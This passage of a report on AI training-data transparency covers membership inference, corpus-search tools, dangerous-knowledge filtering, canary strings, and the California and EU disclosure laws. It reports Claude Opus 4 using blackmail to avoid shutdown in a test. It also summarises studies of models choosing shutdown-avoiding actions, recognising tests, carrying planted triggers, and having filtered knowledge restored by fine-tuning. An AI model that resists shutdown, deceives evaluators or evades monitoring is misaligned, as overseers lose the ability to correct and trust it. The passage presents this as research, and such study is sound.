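| **The exact twin** | 0.767 | 13 |

Without a comparison model, the best method scored 0.566 for single documents. The two most useful comparison models require the developer's data and training recipe, so membership inference works best for people who already have the data and therefore need it least. The methods Banaei and colleagues tested also need the probabilities a model assigns to each token, and Maricato notes that developers of closed models increasingly restrict access to these.

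Finding suitable pairs is hard too. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted also became easier for the model to predict, because it had trained on many similar papers. This side effect was almost twice as large as the effect of inserting a paper. A publisher that compared its articles with the wrong kind of text could therefore wrongly conclude that the developer had used them. Even with the full data, a fair comparison is sometimes impossible. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark built from OLMo 2's training data, leaves out the Wikipedia text from pretraining because there was no suitable unused text to compare it with.

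Repetition makes detection easier. When Banaei and colleagues inserted each paper eight times, they detected 79 per cent of them at the same false-alarm rate, although they tested only about 100 pairs. So the method may work for a widely copied news story but fail for a blog post that appeared once.

### Looking the answer up

When the corpus is open, outsiders can check this directly. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes Ai2's tool of the same name, which traces a model's output back to trillions of training tokens. A user can see which phrases in an OLMo model's answer appear word for word in the training data, and open the documents that contain them.

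OLMoTrace depends on an index that sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, a little like a dictionary, so a computer can jump to any phrase without reading everything before it. The tool splits the model's answer into tokens and, starting from each word, looks up the longest run of tokens that occurs in the corpus. It then discards any run that lies inside a longer one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an answer about the singer Celine Dion in which the tool matched phrases such as "Her career took off when she won the 1988".

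Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, at the University of Southern Denmark, built an index that can be searched for exact passages in Olmo 3's pretraining data, as reported in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026). A year earlier, *RECAP* (2025), a study of copyrighted text in models, had called exact checks computationally infeasible for Dolma, then the main OLMo corpus, which contained more than 12 terabytes of text. The Olmo 3 index covers about six trillion tokens and takes up 52 terabytes. Building it took 60,000 to 70,000 processor hours, or roughly three days on a thousand processors. In a trial with 360 passages from the training data of the models the researchers studied, their search found the exact text every time.

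This index let Barmina and colleagues study what models copy in ordinary use, when no one is trying to extract training data. They gave three fully open models everyday sentences, text close to the subjects of the training data, and the openings of training documents. The models copied far less from the training data after everyday sentences than after document openings. With no prompt, they often copied at least as much as after document openings, but most of this was software licences, code and templates. The researchers point out that their method cannot be used on most open-weight models, because it needs the complete training data.

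A search for exact matches can miss text that has been altered. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace did poorly on longer pieces of code after someone renamed the variables, because each new name interrupts the match. A match also doesn't prove that the model copied the document. The model may have written a common phrase independently, or guessed a real Enron email address from the company's usual first-name-and-surname pattern.

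### Abuse images in LAION-5B

Some material is illegal to possess, whatever a model does with it. In 2022 a German non-profit published LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to online images with their captions. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including versions of Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list contained more than 3,000 links to suspected images of child sexual abuse, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them.

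Thiel could check the images without looking at them by comparing their digital fingerprints with fingerprints of known abuse images, which child-protection bodies collect for this purpose. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in 2024, after removing links that matched lists from such bodies.

Testing the image generators could not have replaced this search. Making a model produce such images would be a crime in many countries. Even if a model did produce them, that wouldn't prove its training data contained real ones, because a model can combine things it learned from lawful pictures. Thiel's method mainly finds images that are already known, so the true number was probably higher, but outsiders can't establish even a minimum for a private dataset.

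### What inspection can miss

People who have the training data may still not know what is in it. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need more than 30,000 years to get through six trillion tokens. Inspectors have to use searches, samples and other AI models, and they find mainly what they thought to look for. Standard filters missed the reworded test questions in Olmo 3's data, but once the data was public, other people could try a better method.

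Some influences may not be visible even in the training data. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from seemingly unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment. The researchers told one model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on those numbers. The data never mentioned cats, but when asked about its favourite animal, the second model sometimes chose cats with enthusiasm.

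Cloud and colleagues saw subliminal learning reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and also found it in Qwen2.5-7B. Another group found it in a small Gemma model. Researchers disagree about how widely it occurs. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. If that is right, subliminal learning may matter less for models trained in other ways.

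If the effect is general, an inspector who read every number in the student's training data would find nothing wrong. Records of where the data came from would help, because they would identify the teacher and include its instructions. Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models, so an inspector needs such records as well as the text.

A tester could have found the student's trait with one question about animals. A planted trigger phrase is the opposite case, because a tester is unlikely to guess it but it is in the training data. Auditors who suspect a hidden fault therefore have good reason to ask for both the model and its data. They can then try suspicious phrases from the data on the model, and search the data for the source of any strange behaviour.

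## Should dangerous material be kept out of training sets and public datasets?

An auditor needs to search the whole corpus, but some of its text might help someone make a weapon. Keeping the corpus private protects the public from that text but not from a model that has learned it. Leaving the text out of training keeps the model from learning it, but the text usually stays on the web, where other developers can collect it.

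### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

People who have a model's weights can often undo safeguards added after pretraining, because these tend to suppress knowledge without removing it. A few hundred steps of further training are usually enough. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025; published at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026) tested whether a model would be harder to misuse if it had never learned the material. The study focused on weapons-related biology and measured models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public test of harmless knowledge closely related to the dangerous subject.

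Their filter has two stages, because examining hundreds of millions of documents closely would take a lot of computing. A program first looks for 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from papers on the subject. It keeps any document with fewer than two of them, which lets through about 92 per cent of the corpus using very little computing. A small classifier then checks the rest and rejects documents that resemble the dangerous material. Building and running both stages took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train one model.

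The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They left the data for one model unfiltered. For another, they used only the word list and removed everything it flagged, which was 8 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9 per cent of a smaller, higher-quality collection used at the end. For a third, they filtered the pretraining documents with the word list alone and the final collection with both the word list and the classifier.

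| | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, options hidden | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No filter** | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| **Word list throughout** | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| **Word list, with the classifier at the end** | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score 25 per cent on either biology test. When the options were hidden, the researchers calculated which of the four answers each model gave the highest probability, and the filtered models scored about the same as guessing. Filtering barely changed the general score, which averages four tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. But the researchers warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests don't detect.

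They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on papers about the removed subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as earlier safeguards had. The main safeguard used for comparison was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of harmful text. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but taught the filtered models nothing about the removed subject.

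Ten thousand steps is still a modest obstacle. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think an attacker would have more trouble getting good data. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

A filtered model can also use information that somebody gives it. The researchers prepared 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defense they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. An AI agent with a search tool could find the text on its own. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same tool could read the text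 without a model's help. That is a good answer for single facts, but a weaker one for somebody who needs help understanding and combining many difficult papers.

For a closed model, this limitation could even be useful. A developer could train the model without the dangerous knowledge, then let vetted scientists connect it to a restricted database.

### Finer filters and other methods

O'Brien and colleagues wanted others to test larger models because theirs were far below the frontier. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained smaller models, but in a range of sizes from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, so they could see how the effect of filtering changed with size. They used medical material as a stand-in for dangerous material, because models this small can't do anything dangerous. They also removed individual tokens, so a web page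 about farming could lose a sentence about disease and keep the rest.

Filtering became more effective as the models grew. An unfiltered model could match the medical ability of the largest token-filtered model with about 1/7,000 of the compute. It needed about 1/30 of the compute to match the largest model filtered by removing whole documents. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical examinations, while their scores in science and the humanities hardly changed. Scores in biology, which is closest to medicine, fell slightly.

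One objection to filtering is that a model may need training on a subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions. The model trained without the medical tokens refused these questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, and it still answered ordinary requests. But the model filtered by document refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, so removing whole documents may cause problems that removing tokens avoids.

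Some researchers would rather control dangerous knowledge than delete it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes training a model to produce hazardous text only after a special marker, and to refuse without it. Only the developer's servers can add the marker. This would preserve the knowledge for approved work, but it suits closed models much better than open ones, because anyone who runs the model on their own machine also controls the marker. Nardo (2025), in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, prefers to confine the knowledge to one part of the model. Nardo argues that a filter's mistakes would then matter less. If a dangerous document were mislabeled "safe", the model could draw on the part that already held such knowledge and would not need to relearn it elsewhere.

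### What developers say they remove

O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but none explained precisely what it removed, how much, or whether the filter worked. OpenAI has since said that it used safety classifiers to reduce "harmful or sensitive content" in the data for GPT-5.6, and gives sexual material involving minors as an example. Anthropic says only that its methods for Claude Opus 4.7 included removing duplicates and classifying data. Neither description makes clear whether the company removed dangerous biological information.

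The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) is a little more specific. Beam's developer removed duplicates, pornography and sensitive personal details, and left detection tailored to individual harms for future models. Some companies appear to go further. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi attributes that model's relative weakness at offensive hacking and dangerous biology partly to Anthropic avoiding relevant training. This doesn't show what material Anthropic left out, or at which stage.

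### Do stories about evil AI make models behave worse?

Developers might also want to remove text that teaches a model bad habits. In a test scenario in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail to try to avoid being shut down. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that the company now mainly blames internet text that portrays AI as evil and eager to preserve itself. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*, Anthropic says later versions stopped using blackmail after it changed their training. Outsiders can't check the explanation, because they have neither the training data nor a copy of Claude trained without that text.

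*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of experiment needed, a comparison of four models of 6.9 billion weights. The first was trained on ordinary web text. The second was trained on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI, along with text about hostile non-human minds, together 9 per cent of the pretraining data. The third was trained on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved badly, and the fourth on ordinary text plus a similar share in which they behaved well.

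The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. The bad action was always tempting for an AI with aims of its own, for instance because it would prevent a shutdown. Some scenarios resembled the synthetic documents and others did not. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before post-training.

| | Scenarios like the added documents | Other scenarios |
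|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary text** | 45% | 40% |
| **Discussion of AI removed** | 31% | 22% |
| **Bad examples added** | 51% | 40% |
| **Good examples added** | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI affected the models' behaviour, but adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI. The benefit remained after all four models had gone through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. The good examples lowered the average score on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

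After post-training, the model that had read extra stories about bad AI surprisingly behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to correct once a model has a clear idea of it. Similarly, in earlier studies by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. Based on these studies, O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small number of documents, but works poorly for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes.

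Tice and colleagues tested their models on choices between two printed options, which is very different from blackmailing someone, and they trained only one model of each kind. They also found that good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studied this problem in an artificial dataset. When the share of misaligned examples in pretraining rose from about a third to 100 per cent, the later spread of bad behaviour roughly doubled on the hardest task, from 7 to 15 per cent, but barely increased on the easiest.

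This evidence gives developers little reason to remove science fiction or AI risk research from their training data. Tice and colleagues make an exception for detailed writing about how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because a model trained on it might work out when it is being monitored.

### Keeping safety tests out with marker strings

The same worry applies to safety tests, because a model that has read a test scenario may recognise it and behave well only during the test. People who publish such tests therefore often include a canary string, a long random code that appears nowhere else. A developer can search its training data for the code and remove every document that contains it, without knowing anything about the test.

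This depends on developers' cooperation, which has been patchy. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce a canary string, as GPT-4 and two older Claude models could. A model could hardly guess a long random code, so the training data must have included documents containing it. Dave Orr of Google confirmed that the company chooses not to filter by these strings and uses other methods to remove test questions. Anthropic's public statements imply that it does filter by them, so Claude's ability to reproduce one is harder to explain.

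Searching for the test questions themselves catches copies from which someone has removed the string. But a developer can search only for tests it knows about. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* points out that Google's method could also miss blog posts that show a model working through a problem, or a discussion among ornithologists of the answer to a test question about hummingbirds. Using both methods would catch more, and searching for a string takes almost no effort.

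Canary strings also give outsiders a rare way to check a secret corpus. If a model can reproduce one, the developer's filtering has a gap, but failure to reproduce it is only weak evidence that the filtering worked. However, the strings would be a bad way to label dangerous biology, since anyone could search the web for them.

### Graded access to biological data

Filtering a model's training data does less good if anyone can download the missing material and train the model on it afterwards. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) raises this problem for specialised biological models. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) explains that such models learn from large collections of data on biological sequences, structures and functions. Much of this data is in public databases.

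*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) proposed sorting biological data into Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. The levels run from 0 to 4, with tighter controls for more dangerous data. The proposal would restrict about 1 per cent of biological data, according to an estimate in *Bioinfohazards*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with co-author Jassi Pannu. Pannu told Axios that legitimate researchers should still have access, but that nobody should post such data where people can download it anonymously. She said that some frontier developers, without expert guidance on which data is risky, guess and voluntarily exclude data on viruses.

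Some evidence suggests that the restrictions would work without doing much damage. The Cognitive Revolution describes tests in which the teams behind Evo and ESM, two families of biological models, left out data such as the genomes of viruses that infect humans. The models became much worse at dangerous tasks but kept their useful abilities. *Deep Ignorance* found a similar result for language models. Restricting the data would also strengthen a filter like the one in that study, because an attacker would have to find the missing material before training a model on it.

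A second proposal is to control access to the finished models. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, grades tools by risk and sets out how to define and verify legitimate users. Jaime Yassif writes that NTI supports the same approach for high-risk data, including data on human pathogens that could be used to train new models. Controls on a tool can also leave a record of how people use it.

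The case for open science is also strong. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post from the University of Virginia, praises both proposals but asks how the data levels would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic. Scientists posted the virus's genome online in January 2020, and vaccine developers began using it within days. If the rules had put the genome at a restricted level, each laboratory might have had to apply for access first. An emergency exemption could avoid the delay, but somebody would have to grant it before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was.

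Access controls also hinder legitimate research. A scientist at a small university in a poor country may find it harder than one at Stanford to prove that she is legitimate, and readers can't easily verify a result without the data behind it. Controls do little about data that people have already copied, so they make most sense for new data. Pannu and her co-authors want governments to review any restrictions regularly, but this would help only if governments also lifted some of them.

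### Checking a filter without spreading what it removed

A developer that filters its training data asks people to trust that the filter catches dangerous material and removes little else. That trust matters because censors can use the same tools. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods can be misused, notes that keyword filters can remove particular facts or historical events, and that more sophisticated filters can remove whole viewpoints. If someone manipulates a public dataset this way, every developer who trains on it may unknowingly pass on the omissions.

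Even a filter applied in good faith can remove far too much. In one test set, the word list from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents, but 56 per cent of the documents it flagged were harmless. The harmless share was probably much higher in the real corpus, where the list flagged about 35 million documents, or 8.4 per cent of the total. Removing only the flagged documents that a classifier rated more likely dangerous than not reduced the loss to 0.9 per cent.

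Outsiders would need the removed documents to check those decisions properly, but publishing them would give everyone a collection of suspect texts already picked out from hundreds of millions. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the removed text. This protects less than it seems to, because they started from DCLM, a public web corpus, and someone could rerun the filter on it to recover much of what they removed. Any developer that publishes a filtered version of a public corpus has this problem, since anyone can compare the two versions to find what is missing.

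| What the developer publishes | What outsiders can check | What it may give away |
|---|---|---|
| **The full corpus, including the removed part** | Both kinds of mistake | The dangerous material, already sorted |
| **The filtered corpus** | Whether dangerous text is still there | The removed part, if the source is public |
| **The filter's rules and statistics** | How the rules perform on other documents | How to word a text so that it gets through |
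| **The weights of the filtered model** | Whether the model lacks the knowledge | Little about the removed text, but everything else the model can do |

For a private corpus, releasing the filtering rules and statistics is a reasonable compromise. Researchers could run the rules on their own documents and count the mistakes. But they would have to trust that the developer used the same rules in training, and the statistics would not reveal a filter that also removed, say, criticism of a government. The developer could reduce that doubt by publishing some of the harmless documents it removed by mistake, as long as an independent auditor with access to the whole corpus chose them.

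If the weights are public, outsiders can also test the filtering directly by asking the model about the removed subject and then trying to teach it that subject. A model that still does badly after a serious attempt probably never learned the material, although O'Brien and colleagues caution that a better attack than theirs might succeed. The test won't reveal that the filter also removed harmless text unless somebody thinks to ask about what that text covered.

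## What have disclosure laws achieved?

Developers decide how much to reveal about their filters and sources unless a law requires disclosure. California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026, and in August the European Union began enforcing a similar duty under its AI Act. Both require a public summary of the training data, not the data itself. Developers have since published dozens of summaries, but an author or a researcher would learn very little from those of the largest companies.

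### What California requires

AB 2013 applies to anyone who builds a generative AI system for public use or substantially modifies one. According to the text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), it covers both free and paid systems released since the start of 2022. Before each release or major update, the developer must post on its website a "high-level summary" of its datasets that covers 12 topics. The law defines training to include testing and fine-tuning, so a developer can't describe only its pretraining data.

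The law exempts systems whose only purpose is security or flying aircraft, and defence and national-security systems available only to a federal body, so a secret government project would not have to publish anything. The law also doesn't cover models that a company keeps private, because developers have to disclose only once they offer a system to the public.

Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law doesn't define "high-level" and has no provision on trade secrets. An earlier version of the bill required a "description of each dataset", which legislators replaced with the looser "high-level" wording. Another law firm, Ervin Cohen & Jessup, interprets the change as recognition that a company's selection of datasets might itself be proprietary.

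The law also sets no penalty of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a legislative committee expected the state to enforce the duty through its Unfair Competition Law. The state's Justice Department has asked for money to do so.

### OpenAI's answer to the 12 topics

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is five short paragraphs long and covers all the company's systems at once. The table compares it with the law's list of required disclosures.

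| What the law asks about | What OpenAI discloses |
|---|---|
| **Sources or owners** | Public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, synthetic data; no names |
| **How the data serves the system's purpose** | It helps the systems understand language and the world |
| **Number of data points** | "Trillions of tokens" |
| **Types of data** | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
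| **Copyright, trademarks and patents** | Some data may be under copyright and some is in the public domain; nothing on trademarks or patents |
| **Whether the developer bought or licensed data** | Partners provide access to some of it; nothing on payment or licences |
| **Personal information** | Some data may include it |
| **Aggregate consumer information** | Some data may include it |
| **Cleaning and processing** | Steps to reduce personal information, and "a variety of techniques" to improve performance |
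| **Period of collection** | From about 2018, and continuing |
| **Date of first use** | 2021 |
| **Synthetic data** | Used |

This is useful to ChatGPT users, who learn that OpenAI may train on their conversations and that they can opt out. The law also requires OpenAI to state whether its datasets include copyrighted work, but OpenAI says only that they may, which a novelist could have guessed. The date of first use is also puzzling, because OpenAI had described GPT-3's training data in 2020. Perhaps OpenAI counted only the systems that the law covers.

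Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports that Jacqui Irwin, the bill's author, wanted consumers to be able to "compare competing systems and services". OpenAI's single summary for all its models doesn't let a customer compare even two of them. Ervin Cohen & Jessup think such a summary arguably conflicts with the law's text and purpose.

OpenAI's summary has unusually little detail, but other companies' summaries are also general. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that Anthropic's first filing also left out details of particular datasets. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) follows the law's list heading by heading, but under the heading about the datasets' purpose, the company writes that they further its mission to unite emotional and raw intelligence.

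The state hasn't said whether any of this is enough. As of January 2026, the attorney general had issued no guidance and started no enforcement, according to *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026). *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (Wu, 2025) reports that the company's copyright counsel, Mark Gray, urged California legislators not to go further by requiring developers to tell copyright holders whether a dataset contained their works. He said AI companies were increasingly working with copyright holders, and pointed to OpenAI's contracts with news organisations.

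### What Europe requires for each kind of data

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires everyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including developers of open-source models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the model's training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a form for this summary, which covers every stage from pretraining to post-training.

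| Kind of data | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| **Public datasets** | The names of large ones and a general description of the rest |
| **Data licensed from rightsholders** | Whether it has such licences, and whether they cover text, images, audio or video |
| **Other private datasets** | The names of those already publicly known and a general description of the rest |
| **Scraped web pages** | The crawlers' names, purpose and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of content, and the main domain names |
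| **User data** | Whether it used any, and from which products |
| **Synthetic data** | The names of any general-purpose models on the market that produced it, and a description of other models used |

Developers must list the top 10 per cent of the domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. Small companies can list the top 5 per cent or the top 1,000. Developers must also explain how they respect opt-outs and remove illegal content. They don't have to reveal the mixture of sources, and they report the total size only as one of three ranges. For text, the highest range starts at 10 trillion tokens, so corpora of 11 trillion and 50 trillion tokens are reported the same way.

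The Commission asks for little information about licensed data because rightsholders already know about the deals they signed. This reasoning works for a newspaper that licensed its own archive, but less well for a writer whose publisher made the deal, since she may not know about it and the summary won't name the publisher.

The summary doesn't list individual works either. The Commission recommends but doesn't require that developers answer rightsholders who ask whether the training data included content from a domain missing from the list. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly but won't investigate whether a particular book was in the data.

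The duty began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until a year later. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duty began. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### What OpenAI told Europe

OpenAI disclosed more in Europe than in California because of the form. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers one model in seven pages. It puts the training data in the highest range for every medium (more than 10 trillion tokens of text, a billion images, and a million hours each of audio and video). It names Common Crawl, OpenAI's own crawler (GPTBot), and three earlier OpenAI models that produced synthetic data. It also discloses that OpenAI may have trained the model on data from people's use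 of ChatGPT and Codex.

The form also makes the gaps easier to see. OpenAI should have summarised the domain names, but it listed kinds of site, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals", without naming one. When asked whether it has commercial licences with rightsholders, it ticked "Other" rather than yes or no, and described "broad partnerships".

OpenAI gives the crawling period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but says in its California summary that it began collecting data in about 2018. OpenAI didn't exist in 2013, so some of the pages presumably came from other people's crawls, though readers can't tell which ones.

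### How researchers graded the European summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, devised a way to grade these summaries. They divided the form into sections and wrote 242 checks, 46 of them on scraped data. Each summary gets a transparency grade, based on whether its information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness grade, based on whether people can find it and understand it well enough to act on it.

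*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI still hadn't published any summaries of their training data. The researchers had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. Four of the five passed, including those for Apertus and a Hugging Face model, and the one for Microsoft's Phi failed. The researchers argued that rich companies could manage it if small teams could.

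The threat of fines seems to have changed this. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that it had found 39 summaries by 7 August. By 2 December the running list in its *GPAI Training Transparency* contained 80, of which the lab had graded 64.

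Some of the increase reflects new models and perhaps better searching. But in August the Lab could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, and by December Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek had published theirs.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| **Baguettotron and Monad (Pleias)** | A+ | A+ |
| **Apertus** | A | A+ |
| **Apertus 1.5** | B+ | A+ |
| **Nemotron 3 and 3.5 (Nvidia)** | B | C+ |
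| **Gemini 3 Pro (Google)** | C+ | C |
| **GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI)** | C+ | D+ |
| **Grok 4.5 (xAI)** | C | C |
| **Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic)** | C | D+ |
| **Muse Spark (Meta)** | C | D+ |
| **DeepSeek-V4** | D+ | D+ |
| **Phi-4 (Microsoft)** | D | F |

Pleias is a small French developer that trains on openly licensed text. The largest developers mostly got a C or C+ for transparency and between C and D+ for usefulness. In August the Lab complained that many summaries were hard to find and that most developers who used Common Crawl didn't name the version. Common Crawl publishes separate collections for different dates, and anyone can search them, so naming the version would let a website's owner check whether her pages were in it, though not whether the developer had filtered them out.

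The Lab also found that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Some wording was too vague to show what a developer had done. Microsoft, for instance, wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content. xAI's summary for Grok didn't mention removing child sexual abuse material.

These grades are the researchers' own and have no legal force. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, supported the work and employs Gahntz. The researchers grade the summary rather than the openness of the data, so Apertus 1.5 gets only a B+ for transparency even though anyone can download all of its data. They can't check a closed model's summary against its data, so a good grade doesn't show that the summary is true.

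The Lab's list of 46 models that lack a required summary warrants similar caution. It includes 14 models from Google and six from Anthropic, but also four of IBM's Granite models, even though IBM is the company that disclosed everything the Transparency Index covers about data. The Lab calls the list preliminary, and some entries depend on what counts as a separate model. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which the Lab accepts might be lawful if Sol is built on Luna and doesn't differ from it significantly.

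A low grade doesn't necessarily mean that a developer has broken the law. The Commission wrote in its notice that a summary has to be comprehensive without being technically detailed, and that developers may keep secret exactly how they select data. This could excuse leaving out the mixture of sources, but hardly the domain names, which the Commission explicitly requests in the form.

In October a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, defended the AI Act as a whole as "fully fit for purpose". The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that by then the EU had sent companies more than 30 requests for information, on copyright and other subjects. Such requests can lead to investigations, but Regnier wouldn't give details. The AI Office has about 125 staff for all its work under the Act. According to the Lab, the office is now looking into whether companies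 are complying with the duty to publish summaries.

### xAI's lawsuit against California

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its claim that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". The company argues that the law violates its freedom of speech, takes its property without compensation, and is too vague to follow.

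The speech claim rests on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. xAI wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, which would require California to show that its law is closely fitted to a compelling interest. Few laws survive that test. But courts are more lenient when a government makes a business disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about its product. California says the summaries are disclosures of this kind, and the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports a more lenient standard.

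xAI replies that the law is partly about bias in AI, which is a political controversy. Sokhansanj finds this unconvincing because the law asks about the sources and technical features of data, and nothing about bias. California has since given xAI a little help by arguing in court that summaries let people judge where a system's biases might come from. Still, a list of sources remains factual even if people draw political conclusions from it.

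On 4 March 2026 District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, a test between the strict and lenient ones. He also accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets. But Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* explains that he found xAI's account of its secrets "generalized" and "abstract", because the company hadn't shown how its datasets differed from its competitors'. He ruled only that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win, and left open whether the law was constitutional.

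xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. Three judges heard the case on 18 November. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, thought they seemed sceptical of xAI, since they brought up the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. But according to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

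The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and developers must comply with the law in the meantime. Even a win for xAI at this stage would protect only that company, and only temporarily. The constitutional questions would go back to Judge Bernal, who has paused his part of the case.

The claim that the law is too vague is stronger than it first appears, because a developer can't tell from the text whether California requires a list of every dataset or only a summary like OpenAI's five paragraphs. But this uncertainty makes the property claim harder to win. If five paragraphs are enough, the law probably doesn't expose anybody's secrets. xAI would have a stronger property claim if the state rejected such a summary and demanded specifics.

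### When does a disclosure law take a trade secret?

A trade secret loses its legal protection once it becomes public, so a law that forces a company to publish one destroys it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation.

Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency confidential data to register its pesticides. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that the agency could not use this data to approve competitors' products without compensating Monsanto, at least for data Monsanto submitted while the law guaranteed confidentiality. A company's claim is therefore much stronger if the government has led it to expect confidentiality.

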